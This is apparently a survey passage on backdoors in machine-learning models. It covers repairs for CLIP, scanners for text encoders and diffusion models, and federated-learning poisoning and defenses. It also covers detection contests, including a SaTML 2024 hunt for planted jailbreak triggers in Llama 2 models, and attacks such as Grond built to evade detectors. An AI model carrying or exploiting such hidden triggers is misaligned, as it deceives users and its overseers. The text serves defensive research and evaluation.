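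Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, found a more basic weakness in CleanCLIP. In their test, it reduced the ASR of a random-noise patch to 14.2%, but a patch of colored stripes still worked 62.3% of the time and a "Watermarked" text overlay worked 42.4% of the time. They suggest that the image alterations behind L_SS resemble random noise, so the repair teaches the model to ignore noise but not stripes. Giving L_SS more weight barely helped against the stripes. Adding stripes to the alterations removed a blended stripe trigger, but not the text. CleanCLIP's success therefore depends partly on whether the defender's alterations resemble the trigger.

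Singh and colleagues' own repair, PAR, doesn't depend on such a resemblance. It fine-tunes on clean pairs while pushing both encoders' embeddings away from those of the poisoned model, until the average squared distance exceeds a limit. Training then continues with only the CLIP loss, which restores accuracy. PAR reduced the ASR to 6.3% for the noise patch and 18.1% for the text overlay, with about the same accuracy as CleanCLIP. It is similar to Path-Aware Minimization for classifiers, but uses the distance between embeddings instead of weights.

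A third approach leaves both encoders unchanged. *Neural Antidote* (2025) reconstructs a trigger and then adjusts the text prompts for each class until triggered images no longer match the attacker's class. It reports an average ASR of 0.39% across seven attacks. The encoders still contain the backdoor, so the method protects only users who have the adjusted prompts.

### Triggers in text encoders

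The trigger can also be a word in the caption. Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined text encoders in which such a trigger replaces the meaning of the whole prompt (*Assimilation Matters*, 2025). In ordinary prompts, the tokens attend most to the start-of-text marker. When the trigger is present, they attend most to it instead, so their representations become nearly the same.

Their scanner, AMDET, looks for this effect without searching through real words. It inserts a vector after the opening marker of ordinary prompts and adjusts it by gradient descent to make the tokens' representations alike, move the prompt's embedding away from its original meaning, and make the suspect encoder's output differ from a trusted encoder's. The trusted encoder is an official or earlier version of the same model. Without the trusted encoder, AMDET detected no backdoors in one test.

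Clean encoders can also have such vectors. Wang and colleagues found one in OpenAI's official CLIP that made an image generator ignore the rest of the prompt and draw nearly the same picture each time. AMDET measures the curvature of the loss around v to separate these natural backdoors from planted ones. Planted backdoors tend to lie in smooth, bowl-shaped regions, while natural ones tend to lie in irregular regions.

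On 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, AMDET found 89% of the backdoors, and 92% of its alarms were correct. A scan took five to six minutes. The false alarm rate for CLIP was higher than these averages suggest. In one setting, a recall of 91.67% and a precision of 87.3% imply about 40 false alarms among 300 clean models, or 13%, if Wang and colleagues divided the clean models evenly across settings. For SigLIP, a similar model from Google, AMDET raised no false alarms but missed a fifth of the backdoors. Training the backdoored encoder to keep its tokens' representations apart hardly affected detection, though every trigger in the study was a fixed text that worked on any prompt.

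### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. In the attacks researchers studied first, the trigger is a pattern added to the starting noise, which makes the model generate one particular picture. The attacker therefore has to control the starting noise, which isn't possible if a service generates the noise itself.

Elijah, which An and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the missing label with a shift in the noise. Ordinary starting noise averages zero at every pixel, while triggered noise averages the trigger pattern. To produce the target picture, the backdoored model has to preserve this shift through its early steps. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern τ that minimizes

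‖E_ε[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖,

where M(·, T) is the model's output at the first denoising step, E_ε is the average over random noise ε, and λ is a constant for the type of model. The search needs no clean images. Elijah then generates pictures from noise shifted by τ and checks whether they are unusually alike. To repair the model, the defender trains it to treat shifted noise as a frozen copy treats ordinary noise. An and colleagues tested hundreds of models and reported detection accuracy close to 100%, with almost no backdoor effect after repair.

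TERD (Mo et al., 2024) describes several attacks with one equation and recovers the trigger in two stages, first from a single step and then from several. It flags a model if the KL divergence between the recovered noise distribution and the normal one is large. If the trigger only shifts the noise by r and each pixel value has a variance of 1, the divergence is ‖r‖²/2.

TERD can also check a single input x by asking which of the two distributions makes it more likely. In this simple case, the answer depends on whether

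r · x − ‖r‖²/2

is positive. If ‖r‖ = 10, the score averages −50 for clean noise and +50 for triggered noise, with a standard deviation of 10, so errors are extremely rare. If ‖r‖ = 1, the averages are −0.5 and +0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the test is wrong about 31% of the time. Mo and colleagues reported no errors on either clean or triggered inputs, but a faint trigger should be much harder to detect. UIBDiffusion, a later attack that uses a nearly invisible adversarial pattern, reportedly evades both Elijah and TERD.

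The trigger for a text-to-image model can be in the prompt, where looking for a shift in the starting noise won't find it. T2IShield, a 2024 defense, maps which parts of the picture each word influences. In a normal prompt, "cat" and "table" affect different areas, but a trigger that takes over the picture makes the maps for all the words look alike. T2IShield detected triggered prompts with an F1 score of 88.9%. A trigger that changed only one detail would probably leave most of the maps normal.

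### Federated training and scaled updates

In each round of federated training, the server sends out the current weights G, participants train on their own data without handing it over, and each returns an update Δᵢ, the change in its weights. The server then averages the n updates:

G_new = G + (1/n) Σᵢ Δᵢ.

An attacker who wants to change the model by d can send n·d, which the averaging reduces to d. If training has nearly converged, the honest updates are small and hardly interfere. Abbasi and colleagues describe how a single participant can replace the shared model in this way, and how several attackers can split a trigger so that each update looks less suspicious. In the original experiments, published in 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one participant, selected for one round, to install a backdoor.

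The simplest defense limits the size of each update. In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested norm clipping, in which the server multiplies each update by min(1, C/‖Δᵢ‖), along with a little Gaussian noise added to the average. With 100 participants and C = 1, one attacker can move the model by at most 0.01 per round. This largely stopped the attacks in their tests on handwritten characters, but an attacker who takes part in many rounds can still shift the model gradually.

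An attacker makes progress most easily on inputs that honest participants rarely have. In 2020, Wang, Papailiopoulos and colleagues trained a model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Few other participants had pictures of these planes, so their training did little to counteract the backdoor, and clipping was much less effective.

### FLTrust and FLAME

Other defenses also examine the direction of each update. FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives the server a small clean dataset of its own:

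1. The server trains on its dataset to produce a reference update Δ₀.
2. It gives each participant a trust score, the cosine similarity between Δᵢ and Δ₀, or zero if the similarity is negative.
3. It rescales every update to the length of Δ₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

Suppose the model has only two weights and Δ₀ = (1, 0):

| Participant | Update | Trust score | After rescaling |
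|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, typical data | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Attacker | (6, 8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Honest, unusual data | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |

The attacker gains nothing by sending a long update, but an update that points partly in the right direction still gets 0.6/1.4, or 43%, of the weight, while the honest participant with unusual data gets none. Cao and colleagues reported that with fewer than 100 clean examples, FLTrust could train accurate models when 40–60% of participants were malicious. That result applies to attacks meant to ruin accuracy, which are easier to notice than a backdoor.

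FLAME, published by Nguyen and colleagues in 2022, doesn't need a clean dataset, but it assumes that most participants are honest. The server first clusters the submitted models by the angles between them and keeps only the cluster that contains more than half of them. It then clips the remaining updates to the median distance of all submitted models from the previous shared model. Finally, it adds noise in proportion to that median. Because clustering removes updates that point in an unusual direction, the server needs less noise to remove what is left of a backdoor.

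Both methods treat updates that differ from the majority's as signs of an attack, which is a problem because diverse data is a main reason for federated training. A hospital that treats a rare disease, or a phone whose owner writes in a minority language, can send unusual but legitimate updates. Discarding them makes the shared model work worse for those patients and users, but accepting more varied updates makes attacks harder to detect.

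In 2024, Zhuang and colleagues found that a backdoor often depends on only a few layers. By changing mainly those layers, they planted backdoors in federated training despite seven published defenses, when 10% of participants were malicious.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

An individual update can reveal private data, so many systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum. Suppose three participants have updates of 3, 5 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The server might then receive 8, 2 and 2, which add up to the correct total of 12 but don't reveal the original updates. Because the server can't see those updates, it can no longer clip long ones, compare them with a reference or cluster them.

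Cryptography can restore some of these checks. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version of FLAME in which two non-colluding servers do the calculations on encrypted updates. RoFL, from Lycklama and colleagues, lets participants prove that their updates are below a length limit without revealing them. This makes clipping possible again, but it doesn't stop an attacker whose updates stay below the limit.

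### The CRFL certificate

CRFL (Xie et al., 2021) avoids the conflict by working only on the combined model. After each round, the server clips the model's weights to a maximum length ρ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. When the model is in use, many noisy copies vote on each answer, and the answer is certified if its lead is large enough, as in central training.

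The proof compares the poisoned model with the one that would have resulted without the attack. After clipping, their weights are at most 2ρ apart. Adding noise makes them harder to tell apart, and each round after the attack multiplies a measure of the remaining difference by at most

2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ρ = σ, this factor is 0.68, and ten clean rounds reduce the difference to about 2%. But noise on every weight adds up. In a model with 10,000 weights, its total length is about 100σ, so even noise as long as the weights themselves means ρ = 100σ, and the factor is practically 1. In a usable model, the guarantee therefore has to come almost entirely from the size of the attack and the lead in the vote.

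Xie and colleagues tested the certificate on simple linear classifiers, using data such as handwritten digits and loan records, against an attack in a single round. Like partition voting, the certificate doesn't cover the effect of a trigger on the input itself.

### Which ideas transferred

TrojAI's teams had the same difficulty moving between types of model. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work for images often fail for language, and that each new domain required significant work even when the general approach stayed the same. Abbasi and colleagues add that defenses for image classifiers don't automatically work for object detectors or for models that label every pixel.

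Trigger inversion has transferred best, because when a backdoor pushes many inputs toward one result, defenders can search for the trigger even without labels. DECREE searches encoders for a trigger that makes the embeddings of different inputs similar, and Elijah searches image generators for one that causes a shift that persists through denoising. Both searches fail when the trigger is faint or its effect varies, much as trigger inversion does for classifiers.

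The signs of a backdoor inside a model carry over less well. AMDET looks for unusually high attention from the other tokens in a prompt to the trigger, while Microsoft's scanner for chatbots looks for low attention, so using either rule on the other type of model would mean looking for the opposite of what the backdoor does. Federated defenses had to change even more, because the server has to evaluate participants' updates and may not be allowed to see them.

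## What have detection competitions shown?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their defenses on backdoors they had planted themselves. In a competition, one group plants the backdoors and other groups look for them. The organizers know which models are backdoored and hide the test models from the entrants, so the entrants can't choose a favorable attack or adjust a threshold after seeing the answers.

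### How TrojAI ran its tests

TrojAI was the largest of these efforts. Its test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. According to Reese and colleagues, the models for most rounds were divided into three sets. The organizers published the training set so that teams could build detectors. NIST, the US standards institute, kept the test set on its servers. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, at most about once every 12 hours, and received only scores and logs. The organizers used the holdout set to check whether a team had used its repeated scores to tune a detector to the test models.

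The organizers first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. This measure penalizes a detector 2.3 points for giving a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor and 9.2 points for giving it a 99.99% chance, although both answers wrongly flag the model. In the second image round, one detector had an ROC AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than answering 50% every time. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent much of their time on calibration. The organizers later made ROC AUC the main measure because it depends only on how well a detector ranks the models.

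### Results by type of model

The table gives trigger inversion's best ROC AUC in each of the 17 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list a result.

| Type of model | Rounds | Test models per round | Best ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 (2020–2022) | 100–288 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text classification, question answering and summaries | 5 (2021–2022) | 360–504 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detection | 2 (2022–2023) | 144–185 | 0.93–0.96 |
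| Reinforcement learning | 2 (2023) | 238–296 | 1.00 |
| Android malware | 1 (2023) | 120 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic | 1 (2024) | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 (2024) | 12 | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for the larger models in later rounds, where weight analysis was less accurate. But in the last image round, a linear classifier applied to the models' weights scored 0.99, compared with 0.86 for trigger inversion. Both approaches did poorly on network traffic.

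The perfect score on language models came from a test set of only 12 models, which is too few to measure an error rate. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a detector that guessed would rank the models perfectly only once in 924 tries if half had backdoors. BAIT, the scanner that reconstructs the target text, provided better evidence by also scoring 1.00 on a revised version of the round, at its first attempt and without any tuning.

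These language models were also relatively easy to scan, because a detector can compare each one with the existing model it was fine-tuned from. The test teams used fine-tuning because training from scratch was too expensive. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe language models as an unsolved security problem. They cite the enormous number of possible inputs and newer triggers that their fixed-phrase backdoors didn't represent, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

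### Overfitting and weak backdoors

A detector can do well in one round by learning peculiarities of that round's models. To measure this, the test teams ran detectors from the second, third and fourth image rounds on the models from all three. One team's third-round detectors did well on that round but poorly on the other two. The Purdue team's fourth-round detectors did well on the fourth and second rounds and reasonably well on the third, so detectors could generalize across rounds.

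The Purdue team's fourth-round submissions also show overfitting within a round. After a poor first attempt, its next three detectors did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The fifth did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and was the first to reach the score needed to beat the round. A developer with only the published models would have preferred one of the previous three. The test teams found no sign that entrants had learned the test set through repeated submissions, since scores on it were not much better than on the holdout set.

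In later experiments, many detectors still worked on new architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to training details, such as the suspect model's learning rate and number of epochs. A buyer usually doesn't know these details. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, although the gains on the holdout set varied.

The organizers also left out weak backdoors. In the April 2024 language-model round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. An attacker may need a much lower success rate, for example if many people use the model or one person can try repeatedly. The test teams therefore collected 12 discarded models whose triggers all fell short of that threshold. On these models, the four detectors that had scored 1.00 in the round now had widely varying results, with the worst close to chance.

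Weak backdoors mattered much less in an earlier question-answering round. The official backdoored models had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of how closely their answers matched the attacker's. Most of the discarded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, yet the median detector lost less than 0.05 in ROC AUC on them. The difference may come from the detection methods or from the small language-model sample. A detector's score on reliable backdoors doesn't predict its score on unreliable ones.

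### Removal

TrojAI scored repairs by their fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after)/(ASR before) × (accuracy after)/(accuracy before).

A repair that reduces the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For language models, the organizers used MMLU scores instead of accuracy.

On image classifiers, a team at SRI International scored at least 0.94, while simple weight pruning scored 0.52. The team trained a separate network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, to correct a model's activations as it runs. The method suits a defender who has many similar backdoored models, and it leaves the suspect model's weights unchanged.

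The best score on language models was only 0.52, and the attack success rate after that repair still averaged 66%. Even 0.52 overstates how well the repair worked. The organizers set the first factor to 1 for clean models, which have no backdoor to remove, so an entry that changes nothing gets full marks on them. The leaderboard's averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43. The organizers' own example scored 0.45.

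### Strings that work but are not the trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, began in 2022 with image classifiers. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), it had three tracks (attacks, detection and analysis), and at most 18 teams entered the detection track.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition's track on language models. The track had separate contests for two models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 harmful target texts. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They could read the model's weights and use up to two days of computing on a powerful graphics processor.

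The organizers ranked entries by the average of two scores. One, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measures how closely the model's output matches the target when it receives the submitted string. The other, recall, measures whether the entrant found the planted triggers. For target i, with planted triggers Yᵢ and submitted strings Xᵢ, it is

Recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) Σ_y max_x BLEU(x, y),

where y runs over Yᵢ and x over Xᵢ. BLEU measures the overlap between two texts by counting the short word sequences they share. Each planted trigger is therefore compared with the most similar submission.

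Maloyan and colleagues give these results for the smaller model:

| Method | Recall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | – |
| Three baseline searches | 0.105–0.131 | 0.030–0.056 |
| GCG, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

GCG uses gradients to shortlist token replacements, tests some of them and keeps the best. The winning version almost always made the model produce the target, and most other teams also came close to 100%. But the entrants found hardly any of the triggers the organizers had planted. The winning version's recall was no better than that of random sentences, which share some word sequences with the triggers by chance.

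One reason is that the planted triggers weren't the strongest strings available. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search at a planted trigger, it easily found better strings nearby. The organizers partly corrected this in the final models, where the search needed more steps to improve on the trigger. None of the scoring functions Maloyan and colleagues tried could pick out the planted strings.

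However, planting the triggers had left some trace in the model. One team found that its search for working triggers went much faster if it started from the known trigger for a different target, even when the two triggers and targets had nothing in common. The team used this method but still couldn't tell which of the working triggers the organizers had planted.

This gap limits what an auditor can conclude from a successful search. As with image triggers, a string that works doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, and training the model to ignore it may leave the real trigger working. The auditor also can't search old inputs for signs of an attack without knowing the real trigger. Entrants had the advantage of knowing the exact target texts, which few auditors would know. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap grows with model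 size, but doesn't test this.

Another contest used the same two scores for models that write code. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which turns research competitions into tests for AI agents, describes the contest's task as finding triggers of up to ten tokens for known pieces of malicious code.

### Five models with the same origin

At SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, entrants looked for triggers that work on any prompt. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25% of the human feedback used in this training. Each copy learned a different secret string that made it comply with any harmful request. Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. A separate reward model rated the safety of the answers, and the entry with the lowest total score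 won.

There were 12 valid entries. The table shows the average safety ratings for the three prizewinners.

| String added to each request | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
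| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

The two leading entries compared the five models with one another, since all had started with the same token embeddings. Training on a trigger changes the embeddings of its tokens more than most, so these tokens stand out when one model's embeddings are compared with those of the other four. For each pair of models, the TML team listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most. For each model, they then kept only the tokens that appeared in all four of its lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates, there are fewer than a billion strings of five tokens, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. TML then searched by replacing one random token at a time and keeping any change that lowered the safety rating.

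Mitka recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except for the exclamation mark. For the second trigger, he could clearly identify only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" from the comparison. He guessed "Global" and "ing", helped by the organizers' hint that some triggers were readable English.

Cod used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines its best strings, and did nearly as well as the leaders on the third and fourth models. Only TML and Mitka found an effective string for the fifth model; no other entry got a rating below −1.3 on it. Comparing models was therefore decisive in at least one case, but Rando and colleagues note that a defender is unlikely to have several differently poisoned models with a common origin.

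On the fourth model, a working string again differed from the planted one. TML used gradients to find a string that made the model's usual refusal less likely. This string produced worse answers than the planted trigger and shared no token with it. No other entry outperformed a planted trigger on any model, so the planted triggers were much closer to the strongest strings than in the 2023 challenge. The high poisoning rate, which Rando and colleagues chose to create strong backdoors, may explain the smaller gap.

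### Other contests

A second contest at SaTML 2024 tested whether tools for interpreting image classifiers could help people recognize triggers. It used planted triggers because they give evaluators a known right answer, as *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) explains. One network, for example, learned to label any picture containing a fork as a cicada. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a new record on the contest's benchmark but concludes that helping people diagnose backdoors reliably remains difficult.

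In the Rayan AI Contest, detectors had one minute per model to decide whether an image classifier had a backdoor. The hidden models came from several datasets and attacks. The winner classified about 79% of them correctly and the tenth-placed team about 65%, according to *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), the runner-up's report. These figures aren't directly comparable with TrojAI's ROC AUCs, but they suggest that even simple image models are hard to screen quickly. The European Space Agency's 2025 Trojan Horse Hunt asked entrants to identify triggers in time-series forecasting models, a type TrojAI had not covered.

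The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) tested repairs for backdoored language models on six tasks in classification, multilingual classification and text generation. Its *Tasks and Application Scenarios* page rules out access to the training data, a clean model or information about the backdoor, but its *Starter Kit* provides three backdoored models for each task. If their backdoors differ, averaging the models' weights reduces each backdoor to about a third of its strength.

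The organizers used this simple average as their baseline. It scored 81.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines usefulness with resistance to the trigger, while models trained on clean data scored 87.5. The winning team, AIST_ICT, scored 91.0. An entry can beat the clean models because they also lose points for ordinary mistakes, and a combination of three models may make fewer.

Averaging was less dependable on new models. On the first classification task, it scored within one point of the clean model during development but 12 points lower in the final test. Entrants also submitted answers instead of repaired models, so they could score well by filtering suspicious inputs or combining predictions without removing the backdoors from the weights.

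## How far can published results be trusted?

Most defenses have never been tested in a competition. The evidence for them comes from papers whose authors chose the datasets, attacks and settings. Other researchers have checked such results by rerunning many defenses under the same conditions and designing attacks to defeat particular defenses.

### What the papers test

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and security, and recorded how each one tested its defense. The two most common test attacks, BadNets and the blended attack, were both from 2017, and the newest of the top five was from 2021.

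About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack to avoid it. The share was about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Only about 5% reported running time. Most didn't discuss how the defense affects a model without a backdoor. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, although a defense can lower the attack success rate simply by breaking the model.

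The review gives two versions of its most quoted figure. More than 73% of defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, both collections of tiny images, according to its introduction, but according to its conclusion, that 73% were tested *only* on these. The first version is more plausible, because the review also found that most papers use three datasets. ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, appeared in about 20% of papers.

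### What happened on larger datasets

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four network architectures, five attacks and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The successful runs alone took more than 170 days of computing. The paper lists 15 defenses in some places and 16 in others. Sixteen is correct, because one of the 15 rows in its list contains two defenses.

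The table gives averages over attacks and architectures at a poisoning rate of 5%. Meta-Sift is designed to pick out a clean subset of the poisoned data. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces.

| Defense | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet-1K accuracy | ImageNet-1K ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, no attack | 79.9% | – | 69.4% | – |
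| Meta-Sift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 62.2% | 22.0% | Not finished | Not finished |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 55.0% | 79.6% | 15.5% | 97.7% |

Only Meta-Sift worked on ImageNet-1K. I-BAU and Trap and Replace lowered the attack success rate (ASR) there, but mainly by ruining the model. Anti-Backdoor Learning had an ASR of zero at the two lowest poisoning rates, but the model's accuracy was 0.2% or less.

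The ASR of a ruined model can be meaningless. With 1,000 classes, a model that gives every image the same label is right 0.1% of the time, but its ASR is 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise. This probably explains NAD's ASRs of 50.0% and 42.9% at different poisoning rates, which match 1/2 and 3/7. They seem to be the fractions of ruined models that gave every image the target label.

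Meta-Sift's success on ImageNet-1K also needs confirmation. It ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100, a much smaller dataset, and Abad and colleagues don't explain why the results differ. The ImageNet-1K test was also narrower than the others, because the two attacks with adversarial patterns, one of them clean-label, didn't work there even without a defense. That left only three older dirty-label attacks to test Meta-Sift against.

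Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, which they admit probably made some defenses look worse than they are. But a user who has never seen the attack would have trouble choosing better settings. When the researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defenses, so a good result from a single run may be due to luck.

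Their tests on clean CIFAR-100 data help resolve the earlier disagreement about how much ABL reduces accuracy when nothing is poisoned. ABL reached 79.9% accuracy, the same as undefended training, which agrees with its developers' own result. I-BAU reached only 39.6%.

### BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, provides shared code, trained models and a public leaderboard so that researchers can compare new defenses with older ones under the same conditions. The 2024 version covers 32 defenses. Abad and colleagues object that the benchmark covers only 12, but that was the number in the 2022 version.

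BackdoorBench shows which defense does better in a given setting, while the review shows that results in the usual settings are a poor guide to results in harder ones. Both use a fixed list of attacks, so even a top score doesn't show how a defense would do against an attacker who had studied it. Abad and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks but ran the same five attacks against every defense.

### Training against the defense

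A defense usually calculates some score and raises an alarm, or deletes a neuron, when the score is unusual. An attacker who controls training can add that score to the quantity that training minimizes:

error on clean inputs + error on the backdoor task + λ × the defense's score.

The weight λ sets how much the attacker gives up for concealment. If the model can satisfy all three terms at once, the backdoor works and the defense detects nothing unusual. Otherwise, the attacker loses some accuracy or ASR, and the size of that loss is a fair measure of how effective the defense is.

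Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained a backdoored model to evade filters that look for separate groups of activations. They added a penalty that grows when the model's activations differ between clean and triggered inputs. They trained a second network to distinguish the two sets of activations, and trained the model to make them harder to distinguish. This breaks the filters' assumption of latent separability, which is that clean and triggered inputs produce separable activations. Qi and colleagues later broke the same assumption using only poisoned data.

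A backdoor that leaves no trace in the activations still has to be in the weights, and several repair methods target it there. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 existing attacks on CIFAR-10 against nine pruning and fine-tuning methods, and every attack failed against at least one of them. FST, the fine-tuning method that shifts the final layer's weights, reduced the ASR of Qi and colleagues' Adaptive-Blend, which had evaded the data filters, from 99.7% to 1.2%.

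### Grond and the weights

Xu, Liu and colleagues then designed an attack, Grond, to evade the repairs as well. Most of these repairs assume that a few neurons carry the backdoor and stand out from the rest. Grond tests its own model for such neurons in a similar way throughout training and weakens any it finds, so the backdoor spreads across the network. The next table gives the ASR after repair for ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned.

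| Repair | BadNets | Adaptive-Blend | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| ANP | 1.1% | 67.7% | 94.0% |
| CLP | 49.0% | 99.6% | 87.9% |
| I-BAU | 76.0% | 37.3% | 93.9% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 2.8% | 22.4% | 80.1% |
| FST | 13.1% | 1.2% | 99.9% |
| Unlearning with BTI-DBF | 13.1% | 7.1% | 99.0% |

Spreading the backdoor was the main reason it resisted removal. In a newer type of network, sharpness-aware fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 2.4% when Xu, Liu and colleagues left this step out, but only to 92.0% when they included it. The step lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

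Detectors did no better than the repairs. Neural Cleanse flagged 5 of 20 Grond models at a poisoning rate of 5% and 1 of 20 at 0.5%. Xu, Liu and colleagues credit FeatureRE and UNICORN with no detections. They also report that UNICORN tended to name every class as a target, even in clean models, whereas its developers had found one false alarm in 20.

Published results for the same defense can also conflict. In the table, I-BAU left BadNets with an ASR of 76%. Min and colleagues, using the same dataset, type of network and poisoning rate, measured an average of 2.9% after I-BAU over four attacks, so their figure for BadNets can't have been above 12%. Differences in settings or in the amount of clean data may explain the gap, but the two papers, read separately, would lead to opposite conclusions about I-BAU.

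Xu, Liu and colleagues also tried to defend against their own attack, Grond. They deleted the neurons most sensitive to the real trigger, which an ordinary defender would not know. This removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy for ten of the earlier attacks, but for Grond it also damaged accuracy. Adding noise to the weights failed too.

One defense, CT, worked in some conditions. It looks for poisoned training data by training a model on the suspect data together with clean images that have random labels. The random labels disrupt what the model learns about ordinary objects but leave the link between trigger and target intact, so examples whose given labels the model still predicts are suspicious. With 5% of the data poisoned, CT found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 671 clean ones. With 2.5% poisoned, it found only 115 of 1,250 and wrongly flagged 7,220. CT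 also needs the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

### BadBone and models that users adapt

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) attack a backbone, a large pretrained model that users adapt to their own tasks. The user leaves its weights unchanged and learns a "visual prompt", a border of pixels added around every image so that the existing classifier can do a new task. The attacker imitates this prompt learning while planting the backdoor. The backdoor is supposed to work only when both the prompt and the trigger are present, which would break the assumption that the trigger alone is enough to activate it.

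In the adapted CIFAR-10 models, the targeted attack had an attack success rate of about 98–99%. Yang and colleagues tested six defenses on up to six models. Three of the models had a single target class, and in the other three the trigger shifted each class to the next.

| Defense | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Missed all six models, with anomaly indexes of 1.03–1.45 (the threshold is 2) |
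| ABS | Missed all six |
| MNTD | At least 98% of its 50 classifiers flagged each of the two models based on one network, but only 2–40% flagged the other four |
| NAD | Left the ASR of one targeted model at 99.1%; it was 98.7% before |
| CLP (one model) | Removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR (one model) | Left the backdoor in place, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Yang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the backdoor being dormant. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* likewise says that a clean scan covers only the period before activation. But Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD on the adapted models, with the prompt already in place, so dormancy can't explain why the first two failed. Three of Neural Cleanse's misses were predictable, because it looks for one class that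 stands out and the shifting attack has none. Testing it on the same adapted models with an ordinary backdoor would show whether BadBone or the unusual setting caused the other three. MNTD's successes should also be checked against clean models, since it may flag any model based on that network.

The evidence for dormancy is also doubtful. Yang and colleagues report that the unadapted ResNet-50 misclassified 24.16% of ImageNet images with the trigger, exactly the clean model's rate. Yet their backdoored ResNet-50 misclassified about 28% of images without the trigger, and adding the trigger, a white square in the corner, shouldn't make a model more accurate. The rates for the other two networks also match those of their clean versions to two decimal places, so the test may have measured the clean models twice.

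CLP did better than Yang and colleagues suggest, at least on the one model tested. They count it as ineffective because accuracy fell to 52.1%, but a clean ResNet-18 with a learned prompt reaches only 54.1% on the same task. The backdoored model was more accurate before CLP because the attacker had also trained it on CIFAR-10 images.

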